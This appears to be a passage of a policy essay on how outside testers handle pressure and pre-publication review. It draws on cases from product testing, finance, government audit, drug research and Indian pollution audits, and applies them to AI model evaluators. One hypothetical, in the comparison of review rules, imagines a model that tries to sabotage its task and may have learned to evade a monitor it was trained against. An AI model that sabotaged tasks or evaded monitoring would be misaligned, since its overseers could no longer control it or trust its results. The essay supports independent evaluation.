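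The institutes could improve publication without any new law by committing to publish their own summary of every test of a released model within a fixed time after telling the developer about any flaws. Under this rule, CAISI would have written its own account of its ChatGPT Agent test, and readers of the GPT-5.5 results would have known when to expect AISI's verdict on the safeguards. A developer that disliked the rule could still withhold its next model, but the refusal would be easy to notice if the developer had given the institute access before.

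## Product testers under pressure: AD-X2, Consumers Union and Nvidia

Testers of ordinary products came under pressure long before AI evaluators did. Many of their disputes are over, so we can see what protected the testers and what they lost. The maker of a battery additive got politicians to act against its tester, Bose and Suzuki sued theirs, and Nvidia stopped sending its products to a reviewer.

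### The Bureau of Standards and AD-X2

The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, tested branded products only as a sideline. According to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history, its work for regulators cost $25,000 in 1952, or 0.05 per cent of the budget. The Bureau normally tested a branded product only when another government agency asked, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, or the Post Office, which dealt with mail fraud. The agency that asked for the test owned the report and decided who could see it.

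The Bureau broke this rule in 1942, when it tested a waterproofing paint called Aquella for a man who said he had no financial interest in it. After one summer, the Bureau gave him a confidential report that rated two of four walls "excellent" and did not call the results preliminary. By the following June it rated three walls "good" and one "poor", but it apparently never sent him the later report. He then appeared on behalf of the paint's manufacturer before a New York City standards board, which approved Aquella and published the earlier report in full.

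When two magazines praised Aquella paint, the Bureau's new director, Edward Condon, wrote a letter explaining that it worked no better than other products. The Bureau sent copies to more than 20,000 people who had asked about the paint. Georgia's governor complained on behalf of people who wanted to sell it, and the Commerce Secretary, Henry Wallace, retracted the letter. Although nobody had disputed the Bureau's measurements, it then sent out a summary of its experiments in place of Condon's explanation of what they meant.

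AD-X2 caused far more trouble because its maker disputed the results themselves. Jess Ritchie, a Californian businessman, sold it as a powder that could revive dead car batteries. The Bureau found that the powder was mainly sodium and magnesium sulfates, a mixture it had seen in many other additives.

Ritchie had many satisfied customers, which battery chemistry helps to explain. If a discharged battery sits unused for a long time, lead sulfate crystals grow on its plates until the acid can hardly reach the material inside. Slow charging alternated with discharging can often restore such a battery without any additive. The sellers of these powders told customers to charge their batteries this way, so a customer whose battery recovered could easily credit the powder for what the charging had done.

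To separate the two effects, a tester has to add the powder to only some of a set of similar batteries and otherwise treat them all the same. The Bureau did this in its laboratory and found that the powder made no measurable difference. Time magazine reported in 1953 that the Bureau had tested AD-X2 three times and judged it worthless each time. Ritchie relied almost entirely on testimonials, which involved no such comparison.

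Ritchie had some reasonable complaints. The Bureau had been testing battery additives since 1919 without finding one that helped, and in 1931 it had issued a circular condemning all of them without naming any brand. A manufacturer could fairly suspect that the Bureau had made up its mind before testing his product. The Bureau also ran no field tests, and because it was trying to prove a negative, Ritchie could always argue that a different experiment would have shown a benefit.

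Ritchie found an ally in Sinclair Weeks, the Commerce Secretary in the new Eisenhower administration. Martin (2025), a historian of science, describes Ritchie as using that administration to advance his interests. Weeks saw the Bureau's verdict as an attack on small business. In late March 1953 he forced out its director, Allen Astin, complaining that the Bureau had not been "sufficiently objective".

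On 31 March the physicist Francis Loomis read about this in his morning newspaper and telephoned Enrico Fermi, who was about to succeed him as president of the American Physical Society, according to Distillations. History Today's *AD-X2* recounts that three days later the Bureau's staff found carnations at the front gates with a card "in memory of" Astin and the Bureau's traditions. Many of the staff threatened to resign. On 1 May Astin defended the Bureau's values before some 500 physicists, according to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024).

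Dozens of scientific organisations censured Weeks, and Martin's *Acid Test* credits them with forcing him to back down. Weeks let Astin stay temporarily in April and permanently in August, and Astin ran the Bureau until 1969.

At Weeks's request, the National Academy of Sciences also appointed a committee of eleven scientists to examine the tests. That December, Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reported that the committee had called the Bureau's work "excellent" and AD-X2 "without merit". Astin already had his job back by then, so the protest had saved him rather than the committee's report.

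But the protest was not evidence that the tests were sound. The physicists might have defended a fellow physicist out of loyalty, and Weeks's supporters could have gone on believing the Bureau was prejudiced. The committee was better placed to answer that charge because Weeks himself had requested it, and it settled the technical dispute within months.

The affair still did the Bureau serious harm, even though the testing programme was very small. A Senate committee held six days of hearings, an assistant secretary of commerce resigned, and the affair was part of the reason 2,000 of the Bureau's staff moved to new military laboratories. Another director might reasonably have decided that product testing was not worth the risk.

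### How Consumers Union obtains its products

Consumers Union, the American nonprofit that publishes *Consumer Reports*, has protected its independence mainly through how it gets its products and money. It anonymously buys what it tests at retail prices, and it accepts no advertising or free samples. Reader subscriptions fund most of its work.

A manufacturer therefore can't punish a bad review by cancelling advertisements or withholding the next product. It also can't send a specially prepared unit that works better than the ones customers get, and it has no contract that would let it see a draft or require changes to one. This removes most of the pressures that AI evaluators face, but a manufacturer can still sue.

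### Bose and the wandering violin

In May 1970 *Consumer Reports* reviewed the Bose 901, an unconventional loudspeaker. The reviewers wrote that instruments heard through them seemed to grow to gigantic size and "tended to wander about the room". Bose asked for a retraction, did not get one, and sued for product disparagement, which is a false and damaging statement about a product.

Bose argued that the sentence contained three falsehoods: that the instruments seemed enlarged, that they seemed to move, and that they moved about the room. After a 19-day trial, the judge rejected Bose's first two claims and accepted the third, because the listeners had heard the sound move back and forth along the wall between the speakers, not around the room. In a separate trial on damages, another judge calculated that Bose had lost 824 sales because of the sentence, at a profit of $129 each. With expenses,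 the award came to $115,296 plus interest.

An appeals court overturned this judgment, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in April 1984 in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* The Court started from a rule it had made twenty years earlier to protect criticism of public officials. Under this rule, a public figure has to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the writer knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The trial judge had ruled that Bose was a public figure, and Bose did not contest this on appeal.

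The trial judge had inferred malice, reasoning that Arnold Seligson, the engineer who wrote the test report, knew what he had heard and what "about the room" meant, so he must have known that the phrase was wrong. Seligson testified that he had meant "along the wall", but the judge did not believe him.

The Supreme Court rejected this argument because a witness's implausible defense of a mistake years later does not show that he noticed it when he wrote it. Seligson had been trying to describe an odd effect, and his wording was one possible rational way to do so. The Court reasoned that if an inaccurate phrase were enough, anyone who misused a word could be liable. Some errors are inevitable in free debate, and without "breathing space" speakers will also hold back true statements.

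The Court also required appeal judges to examine the evidence of actual malice for themselves, because free speech depends on the answer. They usually accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless those are clearly wrong. Justice Rehnquist dissented, arguing that appeal judges, who see only a written record, are badly placed to decide what an author was thinking. He also thought it ironic that a rule about criticising officials should protect a loudspeaker review. The majority expressly left open whether the rule should apply to product reviews.

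The decision protects a tester who makes an honest mistake, but Consumers Union had to litigate for years to get it. Showing Bose the draft might have avoided the lawsuit, because the company could have pointed out that the sound stayed along the wall, and Consumers Union could have changed two or three words. But the speaker's designer also maintained that widened and wandering instruments were scientifically impossible, and the trial judge found that the review was right about both. Consumers Union would therefore have received one good correction and two bad ones, and it could have accepted the first and rejected the others only if it kept the final say.

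Even an organisation that buys the products it tests and takes nothing from manufacturers has to consider what its own staff might gain. Seligson held a patent on a loudspeaker of his own, and Bose claimed that he had distorted the review because he hoped to market it. The judge found that Bose had not proved this.

### Suzuki and the word "easily"

Suzuki's complaint was more serious because the company accused Consumers Union of rigging a test. In 1988 *Consumer Reports* rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small sport-utility vehicle, "Not Acceptable" because it rolled over too easily. Sales fell sharply. Suzuki sued for $60 million eight years later, after the magazine had repeated its criticism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case*. The table draws partly on the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Consumer Reports and Suzuki settle defamation suit*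 (2004).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | *Consumer Reports* rates the Samurai "Not Acceptable" |
| 1995 | Suzuki stops selling it in the United States |
| 1996 | Suzuki sues |
| May 2000 | A trial judge dismisses the suit |
| June 2002 | Three appeal judges reinstate it by two votes to one |
| May 2003 | The full appeals court declines to rehear the case, by 13 votes to 11 |
| November 2003 | The Supreme Court declines to hear it |
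| July 2004 | The two sides settle before any trial |

The Samurai had done well on Consumers Union's standard course. The testers then made the course harder, and the Samurai did much worse on it than its competitors. Suzuki pointed out that staff had cheered when the vehicle tipped up. A former employee claimed that a senior colleague, Irwin Landau, had offered to roll the car himself if nobody else could. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the appeal judges who revived the suit thought a jury could find that Consumers Union had wanted a "predetermined result".

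Consumers Union's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2003) gives the organization's side of these events. The testers had reason to worry before they changed the course, because their Samurai had already rolled onto its side in normal driving and other journalists had reported similar problems. Staff had also cheered the same driver on runs in which the vehicle did not tip. The trial judge found it undisputed that nobody had told an employee to manipulate the test.

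Changing a test after a product passes it can be cheating or good safety work. If the testers had picked a manoeuvre only because it would embarrass Suzuki, the result would be weak evidence about the car. But a tester who has just watched a car fall over at low speed ought to look for the conditions that caused it. AI evaluators do much the same when they keep trying to break a model's safeguards until something works, and a developer's lawyer could describe that, too, as aiming for a predetermined result.

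Eleven appeal judges thought that Consumers Union's openness should have ended the case. Their dissent in the Ninth Circuit's *Suzuki Motor Corp. v. Consumers Union of U.S.* (2003), written by Judge Alex Kozinski, noted that the original article ran to some 6,500 words and told readers about both courses, so a careful reader could see the facts on which Suzuki built its claim. Kozinski warned that if a magazine could face trial after such a full account, "this is the death of consumer ratings". Consumers Union's openness about its methods gave Suzuki material for its lawsuit, but it also let readers judge the criticism for themselves.

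Neither side clearly won the technical argument. The US road-safety agency criticised the test because results could vary with the driver, and it later used robotic controllers in its own rollover tests. Government studies also found that the Samurai's real accident record was within the range of similar vehicles. That comparison doesn't show the Samurai was safe, because similar vehicles may also have rolled over too often. No body like the Academy's committee examined the dispute, and the settlement kept it from going to a jury.

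*Suzuki and Consumers Union Agree to Settle Lawsuit* (The Auto Channel, 2004) reproduces the settlement, under which Suzuki received no money and Consumers Union stood by its test. Consumers Union clarified that "easily rolls over in turns" referred only to the severe turns on its short course, not to routine driving, and accepted that readers might have misunderstood the word "easily". Both sides agreed not to mention the test or the lawsuit in advertising or fundraising, and to take down web pages about the case. If either side cited its old publications on the Samurai, it also had to supply the joint statement.

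Suzuki thus got a comment attached to the review sixteen years after publication. An evaluator could do something similar from the start by publishing the developer's objections next to its report, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI audits. Richard Samp, a lawyer whose organisation had supported Suzuki's right to a trial, said that companies in these cases often care more about a public statement that restores their name than about money. If he is right, printing a developer's reply would be an easy way to avoid some disputes, though it would not satisfy a company that wanted the rating withdrawn.

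The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2003) reported that Consumers Union had spent more than $5 million on its defence by 2003, before any trial, and that 24 news organisations had urged the Supreme Court to take the case, warning that almost any product review would otherwise be at risk. Consumers Union kept its finding and paid no damages, so its legal protection worked in the end. A smaller tester might have had to retract a correct finding because it could not afford a defence.

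### Nvidia and Hardware Unboxed

Reviewers of computer hardware usually depend on manufacturers for early samples, because many readers decide what to buy on the day a product goes on sale. A reviewer who waits to buy the product publishes late and loses much of the audience. In December 2020, graphics cards were also so scarce that a reviewer willing to buy one might not have found any for sale.

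That month Nvidia told Hardware Unboxed, an Australian YouTube channel, that it would stop sending the channel Founders Edition cards, the models Nvidia sells under its own name. Nvidia objected to the channel's emphasis on rasterisation, the standard way of drawing a game's graphics. It wanted more attention for ray tracing, a more realistic but slower method in which its cards were ahead of AMD's. Nvidia offered to reconsider "should your editorial direction change".

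Nvidia had some basis for its complaint. A review that ignored an important feature would serve buyers badly, and no company has to give away its products. But Hardware Unboxed did test ray tracing, and readers rely on reviewers to make judgements such as its view that most games still did not use the feature. If Nvidia disagreed, it could have published its own figures.

The threat became public because Nvidia had put it in an email and the channel disclosed it. Other reviewers objected loudly, including Linus Sebastian, who has one of the largest technology audiences on YouTube. Nvidia apologised and reversed the decision within days.

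Publicity worked quickly for several reasons. The email linked access to editorial direction in writing, so Nvidia could not plausibly blame a shortage of cards. Hardware Unboxed had its own audience and could still get cards from the companies that build them using Nvidia's chips, so it could risk a dispute. Nvidia was also trying to sell cards to the people reading about the dispute. A reviewer without these advantages might have changed its coverage without telling anyone.

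Nvidia still controlled access after the reversal. In May 2025 reviewers complained that it had withheld the driver for another card, the RTX 5060, until the day of sale, but had offered it early to some outlets that would test games and settings Nvidia chose. The driver is software the card needs to work properly. Gamers Nexus, an American channel, also alleged that Nvidia had made interviews with its engineers conditional on reviews including results from multi-frame generation, in which AI creates extra frames between those the card has drawn. Rival cards had no equivalent feature.

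These are the reviewers' accounts, and Nvidia may have had ordinary reasons for finishing the driver late. If the accounts are accurate, Nvidia pressured reviewers less conspicuously than in 2020. It did not need to ban anyone because it could let the outlets that accepted its conditions publish first. The complaints drew attention to those early previews but did not restore the time the other reviewers had lost before launch.

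### Unreleased AI models are not for sale

Before a model's release, an AI evaluator is in a similar position to a reviewer who has a graphics card but no driver. The evaluator lacks Consumers Union's best protection, which is buying products in shops, because it cannot buy an unreleased model or its training records that way.

It works only partly after release. An evaluator can keep a copy of an open-weight model, much as Consumers Union kept its Samurai, which Suzuki could not alter or take back. But most leading models run on the developer's computers, so the developer can change the model between tests or close the evaluator's account.

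What an evaluator has signed also affects its legal protection and its ability to go public. The Bose decision helps a tester accused of making a false statement. But if an evaluator breaks a confidentiality agreement, the developer can sue for breach of contract, and the truth of the disclosure is generally no defence. Hardware Unboxed was free to tell its audience what Nvidia had written, whereas an evaluator under a nondisclosure agreement might need the developer's permission to reveal a similar threat.

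Independent review of AI evaluations is harder to arrange for the same reason. Any competent laboratory could get a packet of AD-X2 and repeat the Bureau's experiments. But if a developer accused an evaluator of misreading an unreleased model, a committee of scientists would need the developer to give it access before it could say who was right.

Evaluators can still follow Consumers Union's practice by testing a model again once it is on sale, through an ordinary paid account in a name the developer does not recognise. They would learn nothing about training or internal use, but they could find out whether customers received the same model the developer had supplied for the earlier tests. Epoch AI did this with o3 and found that the public version scored far below the one OpenAI had announced.

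## Rules on showing drafts in finance, government audit and drug research

Consumers Union can test a loudspeaker without contacting its maker, but stock analysts, credit-rating agencies, government auditors and drug researchers usually have to deal with the organisation they are writing about before they publish. In finance and government audit, written rules limit what that organisation may see in advance and what it can do in response. The University of California also had a rule, but in 1988 one of its researchers signed a contract that broke it, and a drug company kept her results out of print for years.

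### What a stock analyst may show a company

A brokerage firm's analysts publish reports that advise investors to buy, hold or sell a company's shares, often with a price target. The firm may also hope to earn fees from that company by helping it sell shares or buy a competitor, so it has a reason to please the company. The US rule on this conflict is *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, from FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokers.

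Under the rule, a company may review a report about itself before publication only to check facts. The analyst can send it parts of the draft on these conditions:

1. The analyst's firm first gives a complete draft to its own legal or compliance staff.
2. The parts that go to the company leave out the summary, the rating and the price target.
3. If the analyst then wants to change the proposed rating or price target, the legal or compliance staff must receive a written justification and authorise the change in writing.
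4. The firm keeps the drafts and the final version for three years after publication.

Suppose an analyst plans to rate a retailer "sell" and sends it the pages about its shops. The retailer replies that 40 shops the analyst counted as closed are still open. If that is true, "sell" may be wrong, and the analyst can change it to "hold". But the analyst has to explain the change to colleagues who already have the "sell" draft, and an inspector could later compare the two versions. The retailer never saw the rating, so it had no definite rating to bargain over, although it could probably guess from the tone.

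Most of this was already in the rule's predecessor, FINRA's *2711. Research Analysts and Research Reports*. The law firm WilmerHale (2015) noted that the new rule dropped a provision that let firms notify a company of a rating change. The new rule also barred investment bankers from reviewing draft reports on shares, which the old rule had only restricted.

The written authorisation covers only the rating and the price target. An analyst could keep a "sell" rating but delete the harshest paragraph without explaining the deletion to anyone. FINRA's list of required disclosures also doesn't include the company's review, so readers may not know that it happened.

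The rule also does little to protect analysts' access to the companies they cover. Firms must forbid their employees to retaliate against an analyst for an unfavourable report, but the company concerned can still stop taking the analyst's calls. AI developers can likewise withdraw access from evaluators who report unfavourable findings.

Readers do have one useful check on bias, because every report with a rating must give the percentages of the firm's ratings that are "buy", "hold" and "sell", and the percentage of companies in each group that were recent investment-banking clients. If 40 per cent of the "buy" companies were clients and none of the "sell" companies were, a reader would have good reason to wonder whether the ratings were biased. AI evaluators could publish similar figures about who pays them or gives them access, but most have written too few reports for the figures to be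 very informative yet.

### A day's notice of a credit rating

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The EU's Credit Rating Agencies Regulation requires an agency to tell the borrower its rating, and the main reasons for it, before publishing. The rule originally required 12 hours' notice. The minimum is now 24 hours, according to *Disclosure and Presentation of Credit Ratings* (2023), an answer from ESMA, the EU's financial markets supervisor.

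The notice must arrive during the borrower's working hours. If an agency sends it on a Friday night, the 24 hours start when the office opens on Monday. The borrower can use the time to point out factual errors. If it replies early that it has found none, the agency may publish at once. The agency must also tell readers whether it changed the rating after showing it to the borrower, which is more than FINRA requires of a stock analyst.

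The European Union's regulation (2024) exempts private ratings that an agency prepares for a single client and does not intend for the public. In 2013, the European Union extended its rules on accuracy and conflicts of interest to rating outlooks, which are opinions on the likely direction of a rating, because outlooks can affect markets as much as ratings do.

The borrower sees the rating itself, which an American stock analyst must hold back. This is probably hard to avoid, because the rating is the agency's main product and a borrower that read all the reasons for it could usually work out the result. A company that knows its rating will fall has information its investors lack, but the short notice gives it less time to lobby the agency or leak the news.

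A day would often be too short for a developer to check a draft AI evaluation. The developer could spot a wrong date or model name in that time, but it might need much longer to trace what an agent did across hundreds of transcripts. OpenAI responded to one draft of the Hugging Face report by assembling about 1,000 more transcripts, which it could hardly have done in a day.

### Government auditors print the reply

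The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for the US Congress and writes standards that other public auditors follow. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024) apply to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. These audits assess how well a programme works, so they resemble AI evaluations more than financial audits do.

The audited body can dispute anything in the draft, including the conclusions. Under the GAO standards, auditors have to include its written comments in the report or summarise them. If a comment contradicts the draft, the auditors consider whether it is valid and backed by evidence. They change the report if it is, and otherwise explain in the report why they disagree. If the body refuses to comment, or cannot do so within a reasonable time, the auditors may publish anyway and tell readers that it did not comment.

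Under GAO's *Agency Protocols* (2019), its staff first meet the audited agency to confirm that their key facts are correct, current and complete. They may discuss preliminary conclusions at this meeting but do not provide them in writing. GAO then sends the agency the draft, and the agency generally has 7 to 30 days to respond. In rare cases, the head of GAO can allow longer if the agency shows that it needs the time and that the extension will probably make the report more accurate.

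GAO asks for a single position from the whole agency, with reasons for any disagreement. It usually reprints the agency's letter in an appendix and states its own view of each dispute. To continue a dispute, the agency must send any supporting documents it has.

Members of Congress who requested a GAO audit can get the draft when the audited agency does. If the agency then persuades GAO to drop a finding, the members can see that it was dropped. An AI evaluator could get much of the same protection by sending its draft to the developer's board or a regulator on the day the managers receive it.

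If GAO is concerned that a draft might leak, it can ask officials to read it in front of GAO staff, take notes and return every copy.

The agency has much more control over the release of classified or sensitive information than over the report's conclusions. GAO does not decide what is classified or sensitive, so it asks the agency to review the draft and mark such material. Auditors must then tell readers that they omitted information and why, though a general description is enough. They must also consider whether the omission could distort the results or hide improper or illegal practices, and if so, reword the report. They can put the full details in a separate report for people with permission to read them.

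These arrangements have weak points. GAO does not reprint "technical comments", which are supposed to be about facts or editing, so an agency could try to keep a request for a milder adjective out of the published report by presenting it as editing. The standards also let the terms of an engagement restrict who receives a report. An auditor working for a private client could therefore follow the standards and still publish nothing.

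GAO can let agencies dispute its conclusions without risking future access, because Congress gave it a legal right to their records, which it can enforce in court. Most AI evaluators have no such right to developers' records.

### The levothyroxine study

Synthroid was the leading brand of levothyroxine, a hormone for people whose thyroid gland makes too little of it. In 1987 its manufacturer, Flint Laboratories, wanted a study to show that it worked better than its competitors. Flint approached Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who had recently published evidence that the amount of hormone varied widely between products. Both sides expected the study to favour Synthroid, according to *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial by an editor of the medical journal *JAMA*. Boots Pharmaceuticals, which took over Flint, provided $250,000 for the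 study (Los Angeles Times, *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say*, 1997).

Dong's team recruited 22 women with underactive thyroids. Each woman took two brand-name and two generic products in random order, for about six weeks each, so the researchers could compare the products in the same person. The main investigators and statisticians did not know which product was which. The team measured how much hormone reached the blood, how high its level rose and how long it took to peak.

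Dong, Hauck and colleagues (1997), in *Bioequivalence of generic and brand-name levothyroxine products in the treatment of hypothyroidism*, found small differences between the four products. Relative bioequivalence ranged from 0.95 to 1.07, where 1 would mean that two products performed identically. This range was narrower than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required. The researchers concluded that most patients could use the products interchangeably, and estimated that switching to cheaper ones could save $356 million a year.

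Boots had the results by the end of 1990. Over the next four years Dong's team sent Boots drafts, and Boots sent back scores of objections to the choice of patients, the laboratory tests, the statistics and the ethics of the study. Boots had agreed to the statistical methods beforehand, and its representatives had inspected the work about three times a year. UCSF investigated twice and found only minor, easily corrected problems. The researchers made many changes to satisfy Boots, then submitted the paper to *JAMA* in April 1994.

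*JAMA* accepted the paper that November and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995. Dong withdrew it in a letter that the journal received on 13 January. Her contract, signed in May 1988, stated that the data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. She had thought the clause was routine, and a university lawyer had told her it was unlikely to cause trouble. A different lawyer now told her the university would not defend the researchers if Boots sued.

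Boots was about to sell its drug business, and BASF bought it in March 1995 for $1.4 billion. That July, employees of the company published the data without crediting Dong's team. They reached the opposite conclusion by correcting for patients' baseline hormone levels, a correction that Dong's team had considered inappropriate, partly because it produced negative values. One of them was an associate editor of the journal that printed the article.

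*The Wall Street Journal* exposed the affair in April 1996. In November the FDA told the company, by then called Knoll, that it had misbranded Synthroid and had not disclosed Dong's results. Knoll agreed that month to stop blocking the paper, and *JAMA* published it on 16 April 1997, more than six years after Boots saw the results. The journal also printed Knoll's apology, its objections to the conclusions, and replies from Dong's team.

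Some of the scientific objections were reasonable. Rennie accepted that individual patients' levels of thyrotropin, a hormone doctors use to monitor treatment, had differed between products even though the averages were similar. That difference could matter to a patient who switched products. *Bioequivalence of Levothyroxine Preparations* (Wartofsky, 1997), a 12-page critique of the study, appeared the same year. Boots could have made its case the same way in 1991 if it had let the study be published.

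The University of California already had a policy that would have prevented all this. It allowed a sponsor at most 30 days to comment on a paper, plus 60 more if the sponsor wanted to apply for a patent. But the university did not generally require a central office to check such contracts until 1993, five years after Dong signed hers. Rennie urged every research institution to forbid vetoes and to screen contracts for them. In 2001 a committee of editors from *JAMA* and other leading medical journals announced that they would not publish studies done on terms that let the sponsor withhold publication.

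Few sponsors went as far as Boots, but delay was common. In a survey of 2,167 researchers that *JAMA* published alongside Dong's paper, nearly 20 per cent had held back a paper for six months or longer. Their reasons included patent applications, disputes over intellectual property and a wish to slow the spread of unwelcome results.

Dong's experience shows the risk of relying on informal assurances. The university's lawyers had told her that contracts like hers had never stopped a paper. That was apparently true until her case, in which a $1.4 billion sale was at stake. METR relied on a similar understanding about how OpenAI would use its right to approve reports.

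### The rules side by side

| | Stock analysts (FINRA) | Credit ratings (EU) | Government audit (GAO) | Dong's contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessed organisation sees | Parts of the draft, without the summary, rating or price target | The rating and the main reasons for it | The draft, including conclusions | All the data and drafts |
| When | Before publication, with no fixed period | At least 24 hours before publication | Usually 7 to 30 days to comment | No time limit |
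| Purpose | Checking facts | Checking facts | Commenting on facts and judgements | Keeping the data confidential |
| Who decides | The analyst, but compliance staff must authorise a later change of rating or target | The rating agency | The auditors, except on classified or sensitive material | The sponsor |
| What readers learn | Nothing about the review | Whether the agency changed the rating afterwards | The organisation's objections and the auditors' answers | Nothing |

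To see what these differences would mean for AI, imagine that an evaluator has finished a draft report on a developer's model. It contains four things:

- **Test logs.** The model tried to sabotage its task 200 times, and the evaluator believes that the developer's monitor missed 14 attempts. In fact a backup system caught four of those, and the developer has records to prove it.
- **A confidential training detail.** The developer used scores from the same monitor to train the model, so the model may have learned to get past it.
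- **A risk rating.** The evaluator rates the risk "high".
- **A criticism of management.** The report says that managers ignored two written warnings from their own staff about the monitor.

| | Stock analysts' rule | Credit-rating rule | Government audit | Dong's contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test logs | Can see them and get the four errors corrected | Sees the main result; can correct errors it finds in a day | Can see them and get the four errors corrected | Sees them; can block publication |
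| Training detail | Can see it and correct it, but cannot demand its removal | Sees it only if it is a main reason for the rating; can only correct it | Sees it and can have it removed | Sees it; can block publication |
| Risk rating | Does not see it | Sees it; can dispute only the facts behind it | Sees it and can object in print | Sees it; can demand a lower one as the price of consent |
| Criticism of management | Can check the facts, such as the dates of the warnings | Sees it only if it is a main reason for the rating; can correct the facts | Sees it and can reply in print | Sees it; can demand its removal as the price of consent |

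The evaluator decides whether the developer has found an error, except under Dong's contract. The four mistaken entries should be easy to settle because the developer has records. If they are corrected, the monitor missed 10 of 200 attempts, or 5 per cent instead of 7.

The evaluator might now want to lower its rating to "moderate". Under the stock analysts' rule, it would first have to persuade someone on its legal or compliance team, in writing, that four fewer misses justified the change. Many AI evaluators are too small to have such a team, but they could ask a board member or another evaluator to review the change, as long as that reviewer had the original draft and was allowed to read the evidence.

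Neither finance rule would protect the training detail, because both deal with fact-checking, and a true statement about how the developer trained its model contains no error to correct. A developer would not let an evaluator into its systems without that protection, so it would add a redaction right to the contract, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

Government auditors have a better answer, because they must ask whether an omission would mislead. Omitting the training detail could mislead here, since a reader might take the 10 misses for bad luck when the model may have learned how to avoid the monitor. The evaluator could remove the method and write that confidential information about training led it to think the misses were not random. The public would get the important part of the finding, and a competitor would learn very little.

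But copying GAO's treatment of secrets in full would be risky. Laws and regulations restrict what a federal agency may keep secret, and Congress can often read material that the public can't. If a developer could decide what counted as sensitive, it might mark the two staff warnings as confidential too. An evaluator would need a narrow definition of sensitive information in its contract and someone other than the developer to settle disputes about it.

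Showing the developer the rating, however, does little to make the facts more accurate. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back might also give way if the developer complains about a rating of "high". It would therefore do better to follow the stock analysts' rule and withhold the rating while the developer checks the facts.

Keeping the criticism from the managers until publication would be harder to defend. They may have acted on both warnings without answering them, and the evaluator could have missed this if it read only the messages. The managers should at least get a chance to say so, and printing their reply, as GAO does, would let readers decide whether the explanation was convincing.

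An evaluator could combine the two approaches by sharing the draft in two steps. It would first send the developer the logs and other facts without the rating, correct any errors, and record its final rating with someone outside the team. It would then send the full report with a deadline for a written reply, and explain any later change to the rating to readers. The second step could add a month if the evaluator allowed GAO's longest normal comment period, but a week would usually be enough because the developer would already have checked the facts.

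## Who chooses and pays the auditor: the Gujarat pollution experiment

Rules about drafts do little good if a company can hire an auditor who will write what it wants. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors, and many of the reports were false. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which someone else chose the auditor and paid the fee.

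### How factories bought their audits

In 1995 farmers sued Gujarat's government over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The state's High Court responded by requiring the dirtier factories to get an outside audit every year. An auditor visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

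The system had several safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a factory that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

But auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile factory, the most common kind in the study. A factory that only wanted a favourable report had no reason to pay for a proper audit.

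### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had raised.
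3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these factories, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

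An auditor who wants to please a factory without attracting attention will report a figure just under the legal limit. The table shows how often this happened, counting figures between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit as "just under". The figures for all pollutants are approximate.

| | Factory chose and paid | Assigned auditor, paid from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles just under the limit, as reported | 73% | 39% |
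| Airborne particles just under the limit, when repeated | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants within the limit, as reported | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants within the limit, when repeated | 56% | 62% |
| Gap between reported and repeated compliance | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, roughly a third of the readings reported as within the limit were over it (29 of 85). With assigned auditors, the share was about 8 per cent. A favourable reading was therefore much more believable under the new system, though some false reporting continued.

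Some audit firms worked in both groups at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the new system.

The factories with assigned auditors also polluted less, although the evidence for this is weaker. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference also depends a good deal on a few very dirty factories. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings cuts it to 0.11, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. A case study by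 J-PAL, the economists' research network, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, describes a 28 per cent fall in "air and water pollutants", which obscures the weak result for air.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when it was over ten times the limit. An accurate report on an AI model may also change little if no customer, insurer or regulator will act on it.

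### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment tested the four parts together because there were too few factories to test each one separately. It does not show whether a central pool would have worked without random assignment, or whether either would have worked without the repeat readings.

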